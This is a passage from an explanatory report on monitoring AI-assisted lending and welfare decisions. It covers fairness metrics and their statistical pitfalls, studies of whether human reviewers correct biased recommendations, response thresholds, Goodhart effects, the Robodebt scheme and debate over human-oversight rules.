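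The impact ratio doesn't rely on outcome data, which are incomplete and may themselves be biased. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment or admissions, where selecting equal proportions of each group may be desirable or legally required, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. For a lender, the main objection is that approval rates can be equal regardless of which applicants get the loans. The lender could raise group B's rate by approving its members at random, leaving some of them with debts they can't repay.

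Which error rate matters most also depends on what happens to people whom the AI marks as high risk. Chouldechova analyses cases in which they get a harsher penalty, so a false positive does the harm. Some tools use the same kind of score to decide who gets help. An organisation that offers debt advice to high-risk borrowers, for example, should worry more about the miss rate, because the borrowers the AI misses get no advice.

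All three metrics compare groups, so they can look good even if the AI treats two nearly identical applicants differently. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) distinguishes group fairness from individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for people with the same attributes. The lender can test individual fairness by copying a sample of files, changing only a detail that suggests the applicant's group, such as a first name, and running the AI on the copies.

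The lender should choose its main metric before it sees the results, because otherwise someone can always pick the metric that looks best. The lender may also have to build the display itself. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis, tested eight tools that automate model building and found that very few had dashboards with group fairness metrics.

### The four-fifths rule

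Many dashboards turn red when an impact ratio falls below 0.8. This threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, the agencies would generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference could still count if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if it was based on small numbers.

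Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that computer scientists turned the rule into "the disparate impact metric" and built it into popular fairness software without the legal context. The rule is only one part of the law on disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more. In American employment cases, a low ratio opens an inquiry in which the employer can try to show that its practice is related to the job, but people using a dashboard tend to stop investigating when the ratio is above 0.8.

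A ratio also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. If it approves 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.92, which suggests little disparity. But members of group B are five times as likely to be refused (10% against 2%). The same ratio can also describe very different gaps. Approval rates of 10% and 8% are 2 percentage points apart and rates of 90% and 72% are 18 points apart, yet both pairs give a ratio of 0.8. Showing the approval rates next to the ratio solves both problems.

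### Small groups and repeated tests

Suppose the lender approves 600 of 2,000 applicants in a large group and 24 of 100 in a small one. The approval rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio is exactly 0.80. One fewer approval in the small group would have lowered the ratio to 0.77 and turned the light red.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.80 runs from 0.56 to 1.14, so the data are consistent with a process that strongly disadvantages the small group or one that slightly favours it. If the lender's process gave every applicant the same 30% chance of approval, the small group would still have 23 or fewer approvals in about 8% of months. For a group of ten applicants, chance alone would turn the light red in about 38% of months.

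The same dashboard that flags a gap that could easily be luck can also miss one that is almost certainly real. In the opening example, group B's ratio of 0.92 is well above the threshold, so the dashboard would be green. But with 5,000 applicants in each group, chance would very rarely produce a gap of four percentage points.

More data narrows the interval. If the small group's approval rate stayed at 24% for a year while the large group's stayed at 30%, the pooled ratio would still be 0.80, but its interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.89, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the gap. It's better to show small groups with their counts and intervals from the start than to hide them from overseers until enough data accumulates. Some groups will stay too small for any statistics, like the ten people whom London's facial recognition wrongly flagged in a year. For those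 groups, someone has to read the individual files.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and two age bands combine into 20 groups. If the lender checks each on five metrics every month, it makes 20 × 5 × 12 = 1,200 comparisons a year. At the usual 5% significance level, about 60 of them will look like discrimination even if there is none. These false alarms will probably come in clusters, because chance variation in one month's decisions can affect several metrics at once.

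A common statistical correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that would give 0.004%, which is so strict that the lender would miss most real problems in small groups. A more practical approach is to choose a few important comparisons in advance and treat any gaps found in the rest as provisional until new data confirm them. Only about one false alarm in 40 should recur in the same direction in the next period, so 60 would shrink to one or two. Waiting for new data delays action, which the lender shouldn't accept when a gap is large or the harm is serious.

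### Pooled figures that reverse

A comparison of whole groups can point the wrong way if the groups apply for different things. Suppose the lender offers car loans, which are easy to get, and business loans, which are hard to get:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 560 of 800 (70%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Business loans | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| All loans | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

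Group B has the higher approval rate for each kind of loan but a much lower rate overall, because most of its members applied for business loans, which are approved less often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A manager who saw only the pooled impact ratio of 0.58 might order reviewers to favour group B, although it already does slightly better for each kind of loan.

However, the breakdown isn't always the better view. If the lender's website steers people in group B towards business loans, the breakdown hides that unfairness and the pooled figure reveals it. Adjusting for any other factor can hide unfairness in the same way. For example, comparing only people with the same credit score removes the effect of a biased score. The dashboard should therefore show both the pooled figures and the breakdown, and someone should find out why the groups apply for different loans.

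### Missing and inferred group data

The lender can't calculate any of these metrics without knowing each applicant's group, and many applicants won't say. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 people in group A state their ethnicity, but only 2,500 of the 5,000 in group B do. Among those who answer, the lender approves 50% of each group. Among the 3,000 who don't, it approves 35%. If that rate applies to both groups, the true approval rates are 48.5% for group A and 42.5% for group B, but the dashboard shows them as equal. Showing "not stated" as a separate group with its own approval rate would at least reveal that something is wrong.

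An organisation without data on people's groups can estimate them from, say, surname and postcode. Mistakes in these labels usually make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose the true approval rates are 50% for group A and 40% for group B, the groups are equally large, and 20% of the labels in each are wrong at random. The dashboard will then show 48% and 42%, a gap of six points instead of ten. Mistakes that are not random can instead exaggerate the gap. For example, if the AI also uses postcodes, people who live where most residents belong to group B may get both a lower score and a "group B" label, whatever their own background. The organisation can estimate these effects by asking a sample of applicants for their actual group.

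#### What EU law now allows

In the European Union, data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, even for detecting discrimination. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus widened this exception from 27 July 2026, and according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change affects deployers as well as providers. The invented lender could therefore use such data to check its own decisions under the wider exception, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists as Article 4a.

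Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the processing must be strictly necessary, and that the organisation must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would be enough. It must also pseudonymise the data, control access, limit onward sharing and delete the data in good time. Europe's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January, according to the National Law Review.

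Orrick points out that the amendment permits bias detection but doesn't require it. A lender that never looks for ethnic bias hasn't broken this rule, so an empty fairness panel may only mean that nobody checked. Sex and age aren't in the specially protected category, so the lender can compare men and women under the ordinary data protection rules. After deleting individual records as required, the lender could keep the monthly counts for each group, but it couldn't recalculate old months under a new definition.

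### Do reviewers correct biased recommendations?

European law relies partly on people to counteract unfair AI. Corrêa and colleagues interpret the AI Act's oversight duty as aimed at illegal discrimination, among other risks, but argue that the Act only partly supports this aim, for example because it lacks provisions on organisation-level oversight. Evidence on whether reviewers reduce bias is mixed.

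#### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with lending and hiring professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. The design and results below come from the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

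The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes, and also received money that tripled in value and decided how much of it to pay back. Two kinds of AI learned to predict from personal details who would do well. Unlike the "fair" AI, the "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans.

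Then 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI recommendations, they had favoured women over men. With the fair AI this difference disappeared, but with the generic AI they discriminated against both women and Italians. So a warning and a human decision-maker were not enough to neutralise a biased recommendation.

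The fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality, and the professionals overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and these preferences affected choices about as strongly with either AI as with none. The lender in the opening example shows the same pattern, where fair recommendations went through reviewers who had their own preferences.

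The experiment is a limited guide to real lending. The professionals earned only a few euros, chose between two strangers based on six characteristics, and had no file to investigate. Warnings might also have a greater effect where people could lose their jobs for discriminating. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar result from a University of Washington hiring experiment, in which people's choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI suggestions.

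The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring final outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. In the opening example, each of the lender's 20 reviewers would reverse an average of five approvals a month in group A and 15 in group B. With numbers that small, the lender should collect several months of data before telling any reviewer that they treat the groups differently.

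#### Child welfare workers in Pennsylvania

A field study appears to show the opposite. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the Allegheny County hotline, the same one where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. They compared the workers' decisions to investigate families with those that the tool would have made alone, if the county had investigated every child with a high-risk score. After the county pointed out problems with the data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. The table gives the share of reported Black and white children whose families the county investigated or would have investigated:

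| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% and 51%, a gap of 20 points | 68% and 50%, a gap of 18 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points | 50% and 43%, a gap of 7 points |
| Workers before the tool | 53% and 41%, a gap of 11 points | 51% and 43%, a gap of 8 points |

In both versions, the gap with workers involved was less than half of what the tool alone would have produced. Workers told the researchers that the tool overrated the risk in families who had used many public services and ignored the seriousness of the current allegation. Some also took into account that people may report Black families more readily. Others said they didn't consider race at all and that any reduction in the gap was a side effect of judging each case as a whole.

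Overrides can shrink a gap without correcting any bias. Workers who tossed a coin would have investigated half of each group and removed the gap entirely. In the original data, workers rejected the tool's advice to investigate less often for Black children (about 31% of the time) than for white children (about 35%). Measured as a share of all children, the same rejections seem to favour Black families, at 22% against 18%, because the tool gave that advice far more often for Black children. Workers also investigated about 45% of the Black children the tool had not recommended investigating, against about 40% of the white children. If they had overridden the tool at the same rates for both groups, the gap would have been about five points instead of nine.

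This doesn't show that the workers were biased against Black families, because among children with high-risk scores, Black children more often had scores in the very highest range, which workers had more reason to follow. The result does mean that a smaller gap is weak evidence that reviewers are removing bias. For each group, the lender should divide overrides by the number of recommendations of the kind being overridden, then check how many overrides were right.

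The study has other limits. The tool never made decisions alone, so the 20-point gap is hypothetical and depends on the chosen cut-off. The researchers used corrected scores, which for part of the period differed from those the workers had seen. The accuracy comparison also reversed when the data changed. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers in the original analysis but 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. An organisation that reports such a comparison should probably repeat it with different exclusions and definitions before anyone relies on it.

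#### Which comparison matters

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical". They used data from 2010 to 2020 to study what changed when the county gave workers the tool. The tool reduced the gap in investigation rates by 3.3 points, from about 11. The effect was largest for the highest scores, where the default was to investigate and only a supervisor could override it. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully rule out other causes. The overall gap grew again in later years, although the reduction for the highest scores lasted.

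The two results are compatible, because workers using the tool may produce less disparity than either the tool or the workers would alone. An agency deciding whether to automate needs the comparison with the tool alone, and one deciding whether to introduce the tool needs the comparison with unaided workers.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also tried to separate warranted from unwarranted disparity, since more investigations may be justified if children in one group face more danger. They compared children with the same potential for future maltreatment, using later placement in foster care as a proxy. By this measure, the unwarranted gap fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. The proxy is imperfect because the agency's own decisions affect which children enter care.

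*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) has the strongest design and comes from a different county. In a trial of 4,681 cases, teams of child protection workers could see a risk score for a randomly chosen set of cases and decided the rest without it. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Workers with the tool also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, with no detectable increase in harm. Grimon and Mills estimate from a simulation that following the score automatically would have been less effective and less fair. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the findings about them are uncertain.

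Human discretion can also make disparities worse. Cheng and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail decisions, in which judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations in ways that left larger racial gaps than either the algorithm alone or the judges' earlier decisions had produced.

The lender can make all of these comparisons itself. It can use its log to calculate the gap between groups in the AI's recommendations and in the final decisions. It can calculate the gap for reviewers alone from the 500 random cases a month that they decide before seeing the recommendation. With about 250 people from each group, one month's estimate of that gap has a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points. After a year the margin would be about 2.5 points, small enough to detect a four-point gap like the one in the opening example.

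## Reading the figures together and acting on them

Almost every figure on the lender's dashboard has both an innocent explanation and a worrying one. Reading two or three figures together narrows the choice but rarely settles it, so each of these patterns needs a further check:

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Rival explanation | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides and review time both fall | The AI makes fewer errors | Reviewers check less | Seeded cases, then blind re-review |
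| Overrides rise after a model update | The new model makes more errors | Reviewers distrust the new model | Override precision before and after the update |
| Flags fall while complaints rise | The detector misses a new kind of violation | Complaining has become easier, or the lender refuses more people | Investigating a sample of the complaints |
| Recommendations show parity but outcomes don't | Reviewers treat the groups differently | The AI recommended more bad loans in one group, and reviewers caught them | Blind re-review of overrides, by group |
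| Seeded detection is steady while successful appeals rise | Reviewers have learned to recognise seeded cases | Applicants send in more new evidence | The reasons for the reversals, and a fresh set of seeded cases |
| Escalations fall | Reviewers have become more skilled | Reviewers have given up waiting for answers | Waiting times, and re-review of the kinds of case they used to escalate |

Suppose overrides rise from 400 to 600 a month after a model update. Before the update, 380 of the 400 replaced a wrong recommendation. If re-review finds that 560 of the 600 now replace a wrong recommendation, the new model is worse and the lender should go back to the old one. If only 390 do, the new model is probably about as good as the old one, and reviewers are making about 190 more needless overrides a month than before.

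Complaints can reveal violations that the detector can't find. If a software change puts the same false reason in every refusal letter, the lender's rule that flags letters without a reason will stop flagging any, just as applicants start to complain.

Before choosing between explanations, the lender should check whether the measurement changed, for example through a new definition or detector version. It should also use a control chart to check whether the movement could be due to chance. The lender should apply these checks as strictly to good news, such as faster reviews, as to bad news.

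### One quarter at the lender

Suppose a quarter starts with the same numbers of errors and overrides as the lender's second month. The lender has replaced its original seeded cases with harder ones, and the reviewers catch 35 of 50. By the last month of the quarter, the override rate has fallen from 4% to 2% and the median review time from 90 seconds to 35.

Chance can't explain a fall from 400 overrides to 200. The review time is a bad sign, because opening a file and reading the income page used to take at least 40 seconds, and more than half of reviews are now shorter than that. But if a new screen shows the income figures next to the recommendation, 35 seconds might be enough. The lender should first ask whether the screen has changed, since that takes one phone call.

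The same two figures could come from very different months:

| | Start of quarter | End, if attention slipped | End, if the model improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Median review time | 90 seconds | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Seeded errors caught | 35 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 500 | 240 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 380 | 190 | 180 |
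| Right recommendations overridden | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Errors left after review | 140 | 320 | 80 |

If the reviewers now catch only 22 of 50 seeded cases, their attention has probably slipped. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1 time in 100, if the new cases are no harder than the old ones. The catch rate could have fallen by anywhere from about 7 to 45 percentage points.

If they still catch 35, the lender can rule out a collapse but not a smaller decline, because with so few cases a real fall of up to about 18 points could go unnoticed. Re-reviewing a sample of 400 accepted recommendations would help show whether attention had slipped or the model had improved, since it would find about 13 wrong ones in the first case and two or three in the second.

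The two tests can also give mixed results. If the reviewers catch 22 seeded cases and the AI makes fewer errors, both explanations are true, because the model has improved and the reviewers have become less careful. Errors may be low for now, but the lender has lost much of its protection against a faulty update. If the reviewers still catch 35 seeded cases, but re-review shows that the AI makes as many wrong recommendations as before and the reviewers accept more of them, the reviewers have probably learned to spot the seeded cases.

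#### If attention has slipped

The lender should first limit the harm to people whose applications it has already decided. It can review the quarter's fastest refusals again, since few of those applicants will appeal.

The lender should then find out why attention slipped. The EDPS warns against making the operator a scapegoat. When someone misses a critical alert, it recommends asking why there were so many alerts to handle and why the procedures gave too little guidance. The cause might be a heavier caseload, a new time target or a redesigned screen. The EDPS notes that even the colours on a screen can lead people to accept a recommendation too quickly. Reminding people to concentrate is the easiest response but probably the least useful, because it doesn't address the cause.

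The lender could also change how reviewers work. In the grading workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases rather than check every answer. That finding shows what people found satisfying, so the lender would have to test whether this approach helps reviewers catch errors. For its largest loans, it could have two people decide without seeing each other's answers. After any change, it should seed another 50 cases the next month to see whether the change worked.

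#### If the model has improved

The lender should not press reviewers to return to a 4% override rate, because that would mean asking for about 200 extra overrides a month when only 60 errors remain to catch. It should reset the range it expects for the override rate and check that the improvement holds for each applicant group and loan type.

If average review time fell as much as the median, the reviewers are saving about 150 hours a month. The lender could spend 64 of those on its monthly re-review. It should also keep seeding errors, because reviewers who rarely see one may stop looking for them.

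### Deciding on the response in advance

A manager can read that reviewers caught 22 of 50 seeded errors, agree that this is worrying and do nothing, because nobody has made it her job to act. If an organisation waits until the figure is bad to agree on a response, anyone who would rather not act can argue that the threshold is too strict or that next month will be better.

A response rule therefore needs a threshold, an owner, a deadline and an action, which for serious failures includes pausing the system. The lender might start with these:

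| Figure | Threshold | Owner | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | Fewer than 28 of 50 | Head of the review team | 5 working days | Find the cause and re-review the fastest refusals |
| Wrongful refusals found by re-review | More than 5% of refusals | Head of lending | 10 working days | Reopen all of that month's refusals |
| The AI's daily refusal rate | More than 5 points from its usual level | Manager on duty | 1 hour | Pause the model and check its input data |
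| Gap between groups that review adds | More than 3 points over a quarter | Compliance officer | 20 working days | Re-review overrides by group |

#### Setting the threshold

A threshold has to balance false alarms against missed problems. If the reviewers' true detection rate on seeded cases stays at 70%, a rule that triggers when they catch fewer than 28 of 50 will give a false alarm in about one month in 80. If the rate falls to 44%, the rule will trigger in about 94% of months. But if it slips to 55%, the rule will trigger only about half the time, so the lender should also look at the trend over several months.

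The rule for pausing the model will produce more false alarms. With about 500 decisions a day and a usual refusal rate of 30%, the rate would breach a five-point threshold by chance alone on about three days a year. That is acceptable if a pause lasts an hour and nobody gets into trouble for it.

To set a deadline, the lender can estimate how many people a delay would affect. At 500 decisions a day, a delay of five working days affects 2,500 decisions. In the quarter when attention slipped, those 2,500 decisions would contain about 45 more errors than at the start.

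#### Owners who can act

The owner needs real power over the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test called "tracing", which checks whether the system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. A manager named as responsible fails this test if she neither understands the system nor can change it. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

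*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an Indian ration shop that used the Aadhaar identity system. When the shop denied someone food, no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

The power to pause the system also depends on whether the lender can manage without it. The lender's reviewers have about 40 hours a day between them. If deciding an application without the AI takes 15 minutes, they can handle 160 of the day's 500, and the backlog grows by 340 a day. A manager will hesitate to pause the model under those conditions, so the lender needs a fallback, such as borrowing staff or returning to the previous model version, which the supplier may control. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in late 2027, whether a human fallback is real will depend largely on contracts. The lender should therefore put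 its right to pause or roll back the model in its contract with the supplier.

Finally, the owner should record when the figure crossed the threshold, what she found, what she did, and what the figure was a month later. If she decides not to act, she should record why. The dashboard can then show, for example, that figures crossed a threshold six times in a year, that owners responded on time in four of those cases, and that the problem was gone at the next test in three.

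### When a figure becomes a target

People who have to meet a target often find the easiest way to meet it, which may not be the way the manager intended. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

A minimum quota for overrides encourages reviewers to change good recommendations, and a maximum can be just as harmful. Suppose a manager caps overrides at 2%. A reviewer with 500 cases a month can then override ten. If 25 of the system's recommendations to her are wrong and she notices 19, she has to let at least nine known errors through. Twenty such reviewers would let through about 180 a month.

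Reviewers can meet a minimum review time by waiting. If the software disables the "accept" button for 60 seconds, a median review time of 35 seconds will rise to just over 60, even if reviewers spend the extra time on something else. If the log then shows 4,000 of 10,000 reviews lasting between 60 and 65 seconds, many reviewers are probably waiting for the button. Seeded cases would show whether the extra time improved detection.

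Ranking reviewers by speed can reward the wrong people. Suppose two reviewers each check 500 cases with 25 errors among them. One takes 35 seconds per case and catches 20% of the errors, so she finishes in about five hours and misses 20. The other takes three minutes per case and catches 70%, finishing in 25 hours and missing seven or eight. The ranking puts the faster reviewer first for saving time, although the lender had already set aside 40 hours a month for each reviewer.

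Measures of effectiveness are harder to game, but it is still possible. A team leader whose bonus depends on the seeded detection rate could choose easy cases or warn her team about them. The lender can reduce this risk by having someone outside the team choose the cases, and by always showing the detection rate alongside the false override rate, so that objecting to everything doesn't look like success. It's safer still to use these figures to find problems and not to set pay.

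### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme put volume ahead of checking on a national scale. Before the scheme, the Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with tax records, and its officers reviewed the 20,000 or so files a year that were most likely to involve an overpayment (Royal Commission overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, asked the employer for details.

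The Robodebt proposal was for 866,857 reviews for three past financial years, and from September 2016 the scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week. The predicted savings depended on removing staff from the process. Officials left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the system averaged her income over the period her employer had reported, often a whole year. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 a fortnight all year. The system could then raise a debt for the months when she had truthfully declared no income.

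The people who might have caught such errors were under pressure to meet the volume targets the EDPS describes. A compliance officer testified to the Commission that a spreadsheet in his office ranked staff by calls made and debts raised, and that managers told them it wasn't their role to question policy. Karen Harfield, a senior manager at the department, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions, as The New Daily (2022) reported. Both accounts are testimony, not findings of the Commission.

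The department also had figures it should have acted on. Its 2015 pilots showed that only about 40% of people made contact, so it could have expected to use averaging on most of the rest. By its own count, 99,404 people in the online scheme (76%) had debts based on averaging as of 27 January 2017. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concludes that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at about that time. It reports that the government instead kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, and in 2020 decided to reduce all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

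Targets weren't the only cause. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income wouldn't change. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Reviewing individual debts more carefully would have helped some people but couldn't have made the underlying rule lawful.

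The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends better ways for front-line staff to give feedback, and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The lender could easily adopt the first idea by showing how many problems its reviewers reported each month and how many got an answer.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people mostly can't do what human oversight rules expect, and that these rules can make matters worse. People follow bad recommendations, and when they override the algorithm, they often make the decision worse. The rules still make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person whose job was to catch the error.

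Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate at all, and that evidence supports the form of oversight it plans. The public would then review this case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) build on Green's criticism by identifying a legal incentive for nominal review. Some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation that adds a nominal reviewer may avoid the corresponding duties and leave the person affected with less protection than if the decision had been openly automated. As a partial remedy, the EDPS suggests presuming that a decision is automated wherever people rely heavily on the system's recommendations.

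Others accept much of the criticism but think oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the concern that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems. They say its success depends on the system's technical design, the individual overseer and the working environment, all of which an organisation can influence. The EDPS describes the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", in which organisations design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be wrong or biased. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate people in supervisory roles, involve more than one person in decisions, and publish the results of tests of their oversight.

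These positions overlap. Laux's proposal and Green's both begin with a justification, and Green treats how far oversight can improve as an open empirical question. They disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would keep the system out of use until the agency has shown that its oversight works. The AI Act sets no detection rate that reviewers must reach before a system is used.

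Robodebt supports both sides. Green's first test should have stopped it, because no agency could justify an unlawful way of calculating debts. But officials did have to make a case to Cabinet, and they got approval by leaving that problem out. A requirement to justify a system depends on the information officials provide, which is a reason for Green's public review and for independent audits.

#### What evidence would settle it

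Neither side has enough evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. In a randomised study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That is good evidence that a human check can fail, but it doesn't show how well oversight could work with more time, better training or a different design.

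To support Green's claim about legitimacy, researchers would need to show that oversight rules lead organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected or fixed. They could compare similar agencies with and without such a rule, and look at whom the agencies blamed when something went wrong. Robodebt is weak evidence because its designers were trying to remove staff from the process, not to present them as a safeguard. Evidence that oversight fails even when reviewers have enough time, training and authority would also strengthen Green's argument. If it fails only when reviewers lack these, providing them might be better than using fewer systems.

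Defenders of oversight need trials that compare the AI alone with the AI plus a well-resourced reviewer. These should run long enough for reviewers to get bored and measure harm as well as errors. Grimon and Mills's child protection trial comes close, but it only simulated fully automatic decisions. For many important decisions, letting the AI act alone would be unethical or illegal, so researchers may have to rely on planting known errors and having decisions reviewed a second time.

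Defenders of human oversight also have to account for the time it takes. If a decision takes 15 minutes without the AI and an effective review takes ten, the AI saves only five minutes. An organisation that bought the AI to save ten minutes per decision will be tempted to cut the review.

The lender can apply Green's first stage to its own system before the wider dispute is settled. It could run a trial before launch and count review as a safeguard only if it removes at least, say, half of the AI's errors. By that standard, review would have failed in the first month, when it produced no net reduction in errors, and passed in the second, when it removed 72%. After the first month's result, the lender might still have had good reasons to use the AI, but it would have had to show that a 5% error rate was acceptable without counting on reviewers to reduce it.
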